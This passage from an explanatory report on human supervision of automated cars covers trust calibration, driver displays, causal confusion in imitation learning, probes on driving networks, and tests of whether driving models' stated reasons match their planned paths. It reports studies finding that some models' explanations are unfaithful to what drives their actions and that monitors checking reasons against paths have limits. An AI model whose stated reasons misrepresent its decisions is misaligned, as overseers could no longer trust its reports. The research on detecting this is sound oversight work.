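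The flight simulation also gave people far more practice at catching failures than a modern car gives its driver. People using a system that misses at least one malfunction in eight regularly see that it is fallible, while a driver may go months without seeing a serious failure. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught nearly every failure whether reliability varied or not, so inconsistency apparently helped by drawing attention back from other work. It might do the same for a driver who is also reading messages, but not for one who is already watching the road and expects the car to act.

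### Trust in one situation at a time

Some of the conflict disappears if trust can be specific to a situation. A car that performs well by day and poorly at night is inconsistent on average but may be quite predictable to a driver who takes darkness into account. In the earlier example, a car responds correctly to 99 in 100 pedestrians by day and 80 in 100 at night. If the driver meets 900 pedestrians by day and 100 at night, the car fails nine times by day and 20 times at night. A driver who takes extra care only at night will be on guard for 20 of the 29 failures. If the same failures were scattered at random, taking extra care with a tenth of the pedestrians would cover only about three of them.

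The nine daytime failures still matter, so the driver can't stop watching when the sun comes up.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their trust in this way. Before the drive with the failures, Ebinger and colleagues' participants drove first in sunshine and then in heavy rain with poor visibility. In the second drive, the car also swerved slightly within its lane, and participants believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 out of 7. The average number of takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the share of time participants spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

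Trust, monitoring and takeovers all moved in the right direction, unlike in the colour experiments. But the second drive changed the weather, the car's behaviour and the money at stake all at once, and everyone took the drives in the same order. Participants may have trusted the car less because it was raining, because it was swerving, or because they had more to lose. Only a response to the rain would show that they had adjusted to the conditions before seeing the car perform badly in them.

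Situation-specific trust does not explain the 1993 result, because nothing in the simulation showed participants whether the automation was in a good or a bad ten-minute period. They could not relax in one and concentrate in the other, so they probably checked more all the time. In the 2024 colour experiment, reliability changed only when participants moved to a new site in an imaginary soil survey. The move gave them a visible reason to reconsider their trust, but it still did not change. They could see that conditions might be different at the new site, but not whether the aid would do better or worse.

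This kind of trust works when performance varies with something the supervisor can recognise and has learned to connect with good or bad results. Rain and darkness can meet that condition, but much of the variation on the North Carolina track could not. Car 2 gave both its earliest and its latest alerts on the same curves in daylight. Bauchwitz and Cummings found a possible link between a brighter sky and the early alerts, but it fell just short of statistical significance, and few drivers would have thought to look for it. A driver of that car had no sensible way to trust it more on some runs than on others, and had to be ready to take over on all of them.

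Organisations that see many cars' records can more easily find the pattern and can act on it directly. Topka recounts that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars at the times when children were usually getting on and off buses. In 2026, after problems around construction zones, Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026). The owner of a single car would have needed years of driving to discover that it went wrong in freeway construction zones.

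## Do displays and explanations help supervisors?

A driver who can't tell from a car's record when to trust it might judge this better if the car showed more information. Researchers and carmakers have tried showing people what the car has detected, how certain it is, why it is acting and what it will do next. The table gives an example of each, using the pedestrian at the kerb.

| Information | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
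|---|---|---|---|
| What the car has detected | A figure on the screen where she stands | Whether the car has detected her | Whether the car predicts that she will cross, and whether the planner will brake for her |
| How certain the car is | A warning symbol in low sun | Whether the system has registered a problem | What the problem is, and any mistake it makes with high confidence |
| Why the car is acting | "Slowing for pedestrian" | Which of many possible causes made it slow | Whether it will slow enough, and what it has detected but not acted on |
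| What it will do next | A line on the road where the car plans to stop | Whether the present plan avoids her | Whether the plan will change, and whether the car would have stopped there anyway |

### What the car has detected

A figure on the screen shows the driver that the car has detected someone, but it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians are about to step out, and the car detects 900 of them and brakes properly for 855. Without a display, the driver faces a 14.5% chance that the car will fail. A display that draws everyone the car has detected reveals the 100 it has missed, but the car will still fail to brake properly for 45 of the 900 it has drawn, or one in 20. Such a display in Uber's car in Tempe would have shown Herzberg more than five seconds before the car hit her.

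*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested displays based on semantic segmentation, in which software assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as vehicle or pedestrian. First, 32 people watched five versions of a simulated city ride. One had no display, and the other four coloured in road users, with or without signposts, either on a tablet or on the view through the windscreen. The colouring contained no errors. Trust averaged 5.17 with the windscreen version that included signposts and 4.29 with no display, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

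In a later experiment, 41 other people watched footage of a real drive through Ulm, Germany, coloured by real recognition software that flickered and made mistakes. Trust was almost the same with the display (3.32) as without it (3.31). One participant wrote that the display "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works". The visible mistakes may have cancelled out the reassurance that perfect colouring had given in the earlier experiment, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

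Participants in the second experiment also rated their awareness of the situation higher with the display (21.0 compared with 16.6), but self-ratings don't measure how well informed people actually were. In the first experiment, participants answered one question with a factual answer, how far away the car could detect things, and their answers did not differ significantly between displays.

A display can also show where the car expects other people to go, which would help with the 45 pedestrians in the example whom the car detects but does not brake for, but this gives the driver more to look at. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), 216 people each watched one of eight versions of a drive in Ulm. The versions covered every combination of showing or hiding detected objects, predicted movements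 and the car's planned path. Showing predictions raised mental workload from 9.9 to 12.4 on a 20-point scale, and ratings of visual clutter from 2.5 to 4.2 out of 7.

People who saw the predictions also rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians lower, at 4.5 out of 7 compared with 5.7 among people who did not see them, even though the drive was the same for everyone. People seem to assume a car recognises pedestrians well until they see something that suggests otherwise, and Colley and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of overtrust.

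In both studies of real footage, the researchers ran recognition software over a recorded video, and in the 2022 study they drew the vehicles' paths by hand. The displays therefore showed nothing that a planner had used to drive the car. These studies are good evidence of how people react to a display, but they cannot show whether a display helps people judge a particular car.

People may also get used to the displays' mistakes. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, had 50 people watch six eight-minute drives over three days, with imperfect displays of detected objects and pedestrians' intentions. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. But every participant saw the displays, so watching 48 minutes of ordinary city driving might have raised trust just as much without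 them.

The display's position also matters. The driver at the kerb has less than a second to spare, and a glance at the dashboard could use all of it. Putting the display on the windscreen avoids that glance, and participants in the 2021 simulation found it less demanding than the tablet. Remote assistants can look at a screen without taking their eyes off a road. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding* (Brandt et al., 2025) suggests that detection displays may help remote assistants understand a car's status, but that the benefit may depend on whether the display uses boxes or coloured pixels.

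### How certain the car is

A display that shows how certain the automation is could spare the driver from interpreting individual detections. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a simple symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Their participants did other tasks while supervising a highly automated car. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol took over with more time left before a collision. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet they trusted it more.

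Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, used a row of seven bars on the instrument panel to show how well the car could cope. Drivers with the bars took over faster and could spend longer on other tasks, but they trusted the automation less. The two displays had similar effects on takeovers but opposite effects on trust. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because they did not show what was causing the uncertainty. Another possible reason is that drivers feel reassured when an occasional symbol is absent, while a row of bars constantly reminds them that the car might fail.

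Drivers can apparently use more detail than a single warning provides. In the simulator study *Automation Transparency*, they adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty, and the information helped them calibrate their trust. But instrument-panel displays require regular glances, as Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback*. Kunze's group also tried a light strip and a vibrating seat, which let drivers pay more attention to the road.

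The harder problem is that a car can be wrong without registering any uncertainty. If its detector completely misses a stationary vehicle, the display may look the same as it does on an empty road.

Suppose a car fails to respond to 100 hazards and its driver, with no display, catches half of the failures. That leaves 50 hazards unprotected. Now suppose a display warns the driver before 60 of the failures, and the driver catches 90% of those. If the driver still catches half of the other 40, only 26 hazards are left unprotected. If the driver starts to rely on the warnings and catches none of the other 40, the total is 46, almost as many as without the display.

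### Why the car is acting

An explanation can help an operator distinguish between causes that feel the same from the driver's seat. If the car in Tempe had displayed "slowing for right turn," an attentive operator would have known that it was not slowing for Herzberg.

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on such messages. Sixty-four students drove a simulator that braked automatically for hazards such as debris and jaywalkers. They heard a spoken "how" message ("Car is braking"), a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), a combination of the two, or no message.

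Drivers who heard only the "how" message ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard the combined message. Among drivers who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference. The groups did not differ significantly on the other five measures, which included collisions and missed stop signs. Drivers rated the car as more acceptable when they heard a reason. Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made people more anxious, but their published averages indicate the opposite on the scale as they describe it.

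Koo and colleagues think that hearing only "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to their steering. This is plausible, but the support is modest because only one of six results was significant. The experiment also provides little evidence about supervision. The car was designed to brake whenever a collision threatened, so drivers never had to notice that it had missed something.

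This is a general weakness of explanations, because they accompany actions and the most dangerous failure is often that the car does nothing. The Volvo in the test-track experiment drove towards a stationary object at a steady speed, so there was no action to explain.

Timing also affects trust. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in the DBusiness article *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, says explanations increase trust only if the car gives them before it acts. A driver who has to decide whether to brake also needs the explanation early, but a car can't explain in advance why it is braking for a hazard it has only just detected.

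Explanations can also be wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car that always drove well. Each person saw nine situations three times, with a different explanation each time. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation mentioned a pedestrian. The second gave the right action but gave a cyclist as the reason. The third also gave a cyclist as the reason, and gave the action as merging right.

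| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Would rather rely on it than take control | Confidence in its driving (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.6 | 37% | 5.2 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.5 | 24% | 3.7 |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 2.7 | 16% | 2.8 |

When the car's explanation was wrong, confidence in its driving fell by nearly half, although the driving was identical. Confidence fell further when the action it described would have caused an accident. This may have been a sensible reaction, although it surprised Kaufman and colleagues. A car that reports a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misclassified the pedestrian, and misclassification was part of what went wrong in the Tempe crash.

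A wrong explanation is a useful warning of wrong perception if the car generates it from the same data the planner uses. If a separate program composes the explanation afterwards, the car may have perceived the scene correctly. Correct explanations are open to the same doubt, because a system's stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its action.

Participants could also compare each explanation with what they saw in the video. A driver may not have time for this or may be unable to see the hazard. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system.

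### What the car will do next

The car's plan may be the most useful thing for the driver at the kerb to know. If the display shows that the car plans to stop before the crossing, the driver doesn't need to work out what the car has detected, classified or predicted. If it shows a path through the place where the pedestrian is about to be, the driver can see that something has gone wrong before the car's motion reveals it.

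The plan can change quickly, though. In Tempe, a driver who relaxed after seeing the plan to steer around Herzberg would have been misled, because that plan became impossible 0.3 seconds later.

Showing the plan does not necessarily make people trust a car more. In the 2022 study of the drive in Ulm, participants who saw the planned path rated their trust in the car at 3.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.54 among those who did not. Nobody had to intervene, so the study cannot show whether the lower trust would have made anyone a better supervisor.

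Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced railway signallers at four British centres, where a system called Automatic Route Setting sets most of the routes for trains. The system does not indicate which route it will choose next, so signallers predict its choice from experience and set a different route first if they expect a bad one. They rarely switch the system off completely. Of the dimensions of trust measured, understanding the automation was the strongest, ahead of reliability and competence, which usually matter most in laboratory studies.

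These signallers have had years to learn how one system behaves, and they can often act before it does. A driver whose car has just received an update has neither advantage. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) proposes that drivers practise safely by controlling the car themselves while the new software runs in the background and announces what it would have done.

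Researchers tested a simplified version on ten people, who watched three-minute videos to learn when an automated car would change lanes. Five saw the car drive itself, and five saw only previews of its actions. All ten then predicted when the car would change lanes in eight new situations. The preview group had a smaller timing error (0.67 compared with 1.09) but was less confident in its predictions.

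The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Shen and colleagues weighted each error by the participant's confidence. If they multiplied the two, a less confident group would get a better score even if its predictions were just as bad. Dividing each group's score by its average confidence gives roughly 1.22 and 1.40, which reduces the improvement from 39% to about 13%. Previews are promising, especially after an update, but this experiment is too small to establish that they work. Like explanations, they reveal little about what the software has perceived when it takes no action.

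### Displays for pedestrians

Some designers have put displays on the outside of automated cars to replace the eye contact that pedestrians believe they make with human drivers. For example, animated eyes can open to signal that the car has detected someone. But pedestrians who see the eyes open still can't tell whom the car has detected or whether it will stop.

In *Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles Providing External Communication to Pedestrians*, Wang, Motamedi and colleagues (2019) compared animated eyes with text such as "stopping" and with symbols such as a walking figure. They mounted a panel of lights on the roof of a test car and disguised its driver as an empty seat. Ten people each watched 18 approaches at up to 15 mph (24 km/h) and pressed a key when they would have crossed.

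The displays did not help people decide faster. The average decision time was shortest for the ordinary car, at 9.1 seconds, and longest for the car with animated eyes, at 11.2 seconds. The differences were not significant, but an experiment with ten people could easily miss a real difference of a second or two. Participants said the car's speed mattered most in their decisions. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment by Clamann and colleagues, in which only 12% of people said a display had influenced their decision to cross.

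Participants did like some of the displays. They rated text and symbols as easier to understand and more trustworthy than the eyes, and after 60% of the trials with eyes they said the eyes had not helped. Information about what the car would do, or what the pedestrian should do, was more useful to them than information that the car had detected someone.

Relying on the car's movement is sensible. A car can display "stopping" without stopping, but a car that has already lost most of its speed is much less dangerous, whatever its software has perceived. The display could still be useful in the first second or two, when gentle braking is hard to see.

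### Trust and correct intervention

A supervisor needs to step in when the car is about to fail and leave it alone when it isn't. Average trust is a poor measure of this, because a display can raise trust equally in both cases. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared four display designs against having no display in a virtual-reality experiment with 20 people. All four designs raised trust and made the car seem safer and more intelligent, but their effects hardly differed, so part of the gain may have come from having any display at all.

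Jansen and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Omeiza and colleagues in which explanations of causes helped people predict what an automated car would do but did not directly increase their trust in it. For a supervisor, that is a better result than more trust without better predictions.

Measuring behaviour instead of trust helps only if the experiment measures the right behaviour. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 people in a simulated car with a small robot that explained events and asked them to take over when necessary. The robot gave half of the drivers only accurate information, while a third of what it told the others was wrong. Drivers with the accurate robot took over faster. They also obeyed its requests more often when it gave reasons only if asked.

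But drivers obeyed 231 of the 240 requests overall, which left little room for improvement, and the simulated car avoided the obstacle even when they ignored a request. Responding to a request is also much easier than noticing a failure that the car has not reported. The experiment shows that wrong information slows people down, but not whether explanations would have helped the drivers who hit a stationary object on Volvo's test track.

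*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people rejected good advice and how often they accepted bad advice. An automated adviser recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, and 193 participants decided whether to accept its choice. The adviser was correct on either 65% or 90% of missions. Some participants saw only its final scores for each vehicle. Others also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards it had taken into account, so they could spot one that it had left out.

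The fuller display helped people use good advice. When a recommendation was correct, people with the fuller display both accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 88% for people with the simpler display. People with the simpler display did both less often when the adviser was less reliable, but the adviser's reliability made no significant difference for people with the fuller display.

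The fuller display did not help people reject bad advice. When the adviser was right most of the time, people rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. With the fuller display and a less reliable adviser, they rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the details less carefully when they expected the adviser to be right, although the study did not record where anyone looked. None of this could be seen in how much people said they trusted the adviser, which depended on its reliability and not on the display.

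This is the opposite of what a driver needs, because accepting bad advice can mean hitting someone, while ignoring good advice usually means braking unnecessarily. Participants also had far easier conditions than drivers do, with up to 60 seconds for each decision. Even with the fuller display, they took 13.5 seconds on average to reach a correct one.

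## Can engineers read perception from inside a learned system?

Traditional driving software keeps a list of the pedestrians it has detected, which a display needs in order to show them. Many newer systems don't keep such a list, so their engineers have to use a mass of unlabelled numbers to work out what the car has perceived.

### A list of objects, or none

In a modular system, separate programs for detection, path prediction and planning pass data to one another in a format engineers designed, with an entry for each object's class, position and speed. Uber's test car in Tempe stored these entries, so the NTSB could reconstruct how the car's classification of Herzberg changed.

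An end-to-end driving system uses a single trained network to turn raw sensor data into the car's movements. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a growing shift in the industry towards this design. The network computes long lists of numbers, called its internal activity, between receiving the camera image and producing the planned path. Engineers can record every number, but nobody assigned any of them to represent pedestrians. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, the activity must differ from what it would have been on an empty street. But the difference may be spread over hundreds of numbers, and it may represent something vaguer than a pedestrian, such as an upright shape near a crossing.

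Some end-to-end systems have extra outputs, such as a map of occupied space or the predicted movements of other road users, which give clues to what the network can extract from a scene. But Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, point out that these outputs do not identify the internal features that the planner uses. A network could mark a pedestrian correctly on its map and still choose its path on some other basis.

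### Braking for its own brake light

Many end-to-end systems learn by imitation. Training adjusts the network until it can predict, from each recorded camera image, what the human driver did. The network can use anything in the image that helps predict the driver's action, even something that did not cause it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

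An example with invented numbers shows why A looks competent. Suppose the recordings contain ten images per second, and the human driver brakes for three seconds for a pedestrian. The light is still off in the first of those 30 images, because the driver has only just decided to brake, and on in the other 29. Because A copies the light, it gets the first image wrong and the next 29 right, then makes one more mistake when the driver releases the pedal. In ten minutes of driving with ten such stops, it would be wrong about 20 of 6,000 images, an accuracy of 99.7%. New recordings would not expose the fault, because the light follows the pedal in those too.

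On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, and the network brakes only when the light is on, so it never starts to brake. This is why the image it got wrong at the beginning of each stop mattered more than the others.

This kind of fault could badly mislead a supervisor. If the supervisor brakes for the pedestrian, the light comes on and the network keeps braking. The supervisor might then lift their foot, feel the car still slowing, and conclude that it has now detected the pedestrian.

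A tester can expose the error by separating the light from the pedestrian, which always occur together in the recordings. Network A will brake if the tester switches the light on while the road is empty, and drive on if the tester keeps it off while a pedestrian crosses. The same test on a human driver would show that the light doesn't affect when the driver brakes.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that also relies on intervention. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then test the subsets. With two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, there are four versions of the network. The tester can let each version drive and score the results, or ask an expert what to do when the versions disagree. The number of versions doubles with each extra input, and the method needs the inputs to be separate factors, which the pixels of a camera image are not.

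The dashboard light is a made-up case, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple computer games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous move in a corner of the screen. A network trained on these images predicted the player's moves in unseen recordings better than one trained on the ordinary screen, but scored lower when playing. They also reproduce results that Wang and others obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where only one of two networks received the car's recent positions.

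| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information was better at predicting the recordings and worse at driving. The collision figures varied a lot, so the difference in distance is more convincing. These results fit causal confusion, but they do not show which cue the network learned to follow.

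*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work diagnosed a different problem, in which a network's own mistakes lead it into situations that the recordings do not cover. The paper still calls all these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning", and says that each has its own fix and that no fix is known to work for another. One of them is the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A car stopped at a crossing may therefore be waiting for a pedestrian, or it may be staying still only because it had already stopped.

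### What a probe finds

A probe is a simple classifier that engineers train to read one fact from a network's internal activity, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used probes on models that answer typed questions about images. They began by making sets of images in a driving simulator that were identical except that a pedestrian was present in some and absent in others. They put each image through the model, recorded the activity at every layer, and averaged it across the image to get one list of numbers, f, for each layer. They then trained a classifier for each layer that computes

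z = w·f + b

and answers "pedestrian" if z is above zero. The weights w set how much each number counts for or against a pedestrian, and b shifts the threshold. Training the probe changes only w and b, and the model itself stays the same.

For each distance from 5 to 50 metres, Theodoridis and colleagues trained the probe on 400 images with a pedestrian and 400 without, taken from eight simulated towns. They then tested it on 100 images from a town that was not in the training data. A probe that had only memorised scenery should do no better than chance on those images.

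They tested five models, one of them in two versions, all small enough to be candidates for a car's own computer. From the middle layers of the vision component onwards, probes could reliably detect whether a pedestrian was present. But the probes found no explicit record of whether the pedestrian was walking left or right, which a car would need to predict her path. Accuracy also fell quickly with distance, even for detecting whether an object was there at all. The pedestrian at the kerb is 40 metres away, towards the far end of the range they tested.

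Sometimes a probe found the right information and the model still gave the wrong answer. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, the information never reaches the model's last layer in a form that a probe can read. The two failures look the same from outside. Internal perception requires that later decisions can use the information, so a successful probe does not show that a system has internally perceived a pedestrian.

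A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. The camera image contains the pedestrian, so a network that passes on much of the image will pass on information about her, along with the clouds and the shop signs. Gagvani and colleagues built their driving network on a ready-made image encoder, which they left unchanged while they trained the rest to drive. Such an encoder may well record many things that never affect the car's path.

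The probe may also be making distinctions that the network does not. Engineers train it with the correct answers, so it can learn to tell a pedestrian from a signpost using the network's activity, even if the network itself has never distinguished them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings and no training. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A sensible precaution is to train the same probe on an untrained network, or directly on the raw input, and count only the improvement over that.

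A failed probe is not conclusive either. The information may be there in a form too complicated for a weighted sum to detect, or averaging across the image may have destroyed it. A failure at the model's last layer is stronger evidence. The model computes its answer from that layer using only a weighted sum, so information in any other form cannot affect the answer.

### Does the system use what the probe finds?

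Engineers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its internal activity without changing the scene. In a simulation of the kerb scene, they could remove the pattern that a probe associates with a pedestrian while the camera still shows her. If the car was about to brake and now drives on, the network was using that pattern. If the car still brakes, the network may have ignored the pattern, or it may hold the same information somewhere else. Engineers could also add the pattern when the street is empty. If the car then brakes, that is good evidence that the pattern affects its driving.

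*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to three driving models. One learned by imitating recorded drivers and another by trial and error in simulation. The third, also trained on recordings, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. The models received the positions of surrounding vehicles as data instead of camera images, so the study tests what happens after detection, when a system has to predict where other vehicles will go.

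The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained probes to read which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. In simulated collisions involving the model that imitated drivers, the probes' signal for the area of the crash was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before impact, and became clear only in the last second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in that second, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop under hard braking. The model trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that there was much less to analyse.

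For the intervention, Jeon and colleagues took the activity g that represented one other vehicle and added the pattern w for a chosen square:

g′ = g + αw

α sets the strength of the change, and w is an average over the different times ahead. They left the activity for all other vehicles unchanged and ran the rest of the network. In most cases, they placed the target vehicle's predicted position in the car's path to see whether the car's plan would change to avoid it. In the others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

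| Model | Cases in which the plan changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded drivers | 36 of 59 | 61% |
| Trial and error in simulation | 37 of 58 | 64% |
| Predicting many vehicles | 40 of 64 | 63% |

This is much better evidence of use than a probe alone can give, but it is still indirect. Jeon and colleagues read the car's plan with another probe, so they showed that one part of the internal activity influences another, but they didn't show that the car would have moved differently. A strong artificial push can also create activity that never occurs in normal driving, and the network's response may then be a poor guide to how it usually works. Comparing the push's effect with that of a random push of the same size helps rule this out.

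One result from the same study resembles causal confusion. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, the models they tested left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should have become easier. The models had apparently come to depend on other traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it. More training data reduced the effect. The owner who thought that driver assistance needed more input on long, empty roads may have been partly right, although nothing connects these models with that car.

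Gagvani and colleagues studied a network that takes one image from a front-facing camera, the car's recent movement and the intended route (left, right or straight on). It proposes several paths and picks the one with the best score. Individual numbers inside such a network are hard to interpret, partly because networks often learn more features than they have numbers to store them in, as *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains. Both studies therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature is meant to stand for one thing.

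The features fell into four groups. Without being given the route, Gagvani and colleagues could use these groups to tell with 98.3% accuracy whether the car was going left, right or straight on. The route was one of the network's inputs, so recovering it from inside the network shows that the method works but gives no evidence of what the network sees.

A more revealing test measured how much the features depended on the camera. The researchers combined each of 9,000 images with three routes and two histories of movement. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the route and the movement accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds or so had nothing to do with the camera. That proportion depends on which routes and movements the researchers chose, since more extreme choices would make the image look less important. Even so,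 the result shows that a network's activity may not be mostly about the scene ahead.

Gagvani and colleagues also edited the images, for example by changing a traffic light or adding a stop sign, and found features that responded systematically. When they turned individual features up or down, the planned path changed predictably, including how hard the car would brake. This goes further than the study by Jeon and colleagues because the planner's output changed, though no car drove any of the planned paths.

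To test whether a network brakes because it perceives the pedestrian at the kerb, engineers would add a pedestrian to an image and find the feature that responds. They would then suppress that same feature and check whether the planned braking disappears. If it does, that would be good evidence that the network had perceived her and was slowing because of it, at least in scenes like the ones tested.

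### Driving models that state their reasons

Engineers can also have the system explain its decisions in words. Alpamayo-R1 takes images from several cameras, writes a short explanation such as "nudge left to pass the stopped truck", and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on explanations that link something visible in the scene to a driving decision. People and automated tools prepared these explanations together. Further training rewarded explanations that matched the path, and NVIDIA reports that this improved consistency between the two by 37%.

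The model learned to write what a labeller would consider a good reason for the manoeuvre, which may or may not be what produced the path. Its explanation does not come from reading the network's internal activity. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. A model's reasons could help it drive well without accurately describing how it decided. Their proposed training method improved faithfulness by only 4% over the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions.

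The most direct tests come from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasons that four driving models had written, such as by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" or deleting the reason, then let each model produce a path from the edited text. Because any change of wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They compared the remaining effect with that of blanking out the cameras.

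The table gives their results for the three models they tested on the same real driving scenes. The middle columns show how much the path changed, as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The last column covers scenes where the model's original reason mentioned going left or right.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Reason deleted | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
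| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's paths usually agreed with its stated direction, but deleting the reason affected the paths more than rewriting the decision in it did. The content of the reason therefore seems to have had little influence. The reason and the path more likely agree because both follow from the same images, or from the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives. A supervisor can't conclude from this agreement that the stated reason caused the path.

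Alpamayo-1.5 shows almost the opposite pattern. Rewriting its decision changed its path more than it changed the other models' paths, but its path matched its own stated direction no more often than chance. Deleting the reason changed the path little, so the model can apparently drive without one. Alpamayo-1.5 had extra reinforcement training that the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 lacked, so this training does not seem to have made the stated direction more reliable.

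The 46% may exaggerate the problem, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car. A car that moves left round a truck and then returns to its lane may end up almost straight ahead, or to the right if the road bends that way. Even so, paths with "left" in the reason and paths with "right" ended only a centimetre apart at the median, so the stated direction was almost useless for predicting where the car would go.

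For the fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Its output included a direction too rarely for Manalu and colleagues to draw a conclusion about that.

Their other experiment gives more encouraging evidence about perception. They digitally removed the object that a model had named in its reason, including its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasons consistently no longer mentioned the removed object. A reason that mentions a truck therefore seems to depend on a truck being in the image. But the path did not always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, its new reason described a nudge left for a different vehicle, but the planned path stayed about the same.

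If this holds more widely, a message such as "slowing for pedestrian" would be better evidence that the car has detected a pedestrian than that it is slowing because of her. A message that doesn't mention a pedestrian would be harder to interpret, since these models often give only one short reason. A model that mentions only a traffic light may have also detected the pedestrian or may have missed her.

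Other researchers have asked whether a change in the stated reason could serve as a warning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 clips under eight kinds of sensor disturbance. When the disturbance changed the model's explanation, its path shifted by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. The association is strong, but a severe disturbance could easily change both without either affecting the other. A car in fog also lacks a clear view of the same moment, so it has no undisturbed explanation to compare with its own.

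A monitor could instead check each stated reason against the path that comes with it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains why this is difficult. Each stated reason refers to things in the scene, such as "yield to the pedestrian", while the path is only a list of coordinates. To decide whether the path yields, the monitor has to know where the pedestrian is. Even a perfect monitor would catch only contradictions between the reason and the path. If the model missed the pedestrian, output "road clear, keep speed" and planned a path straight ahead, its reason and path would match.

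### Reading AI models in general

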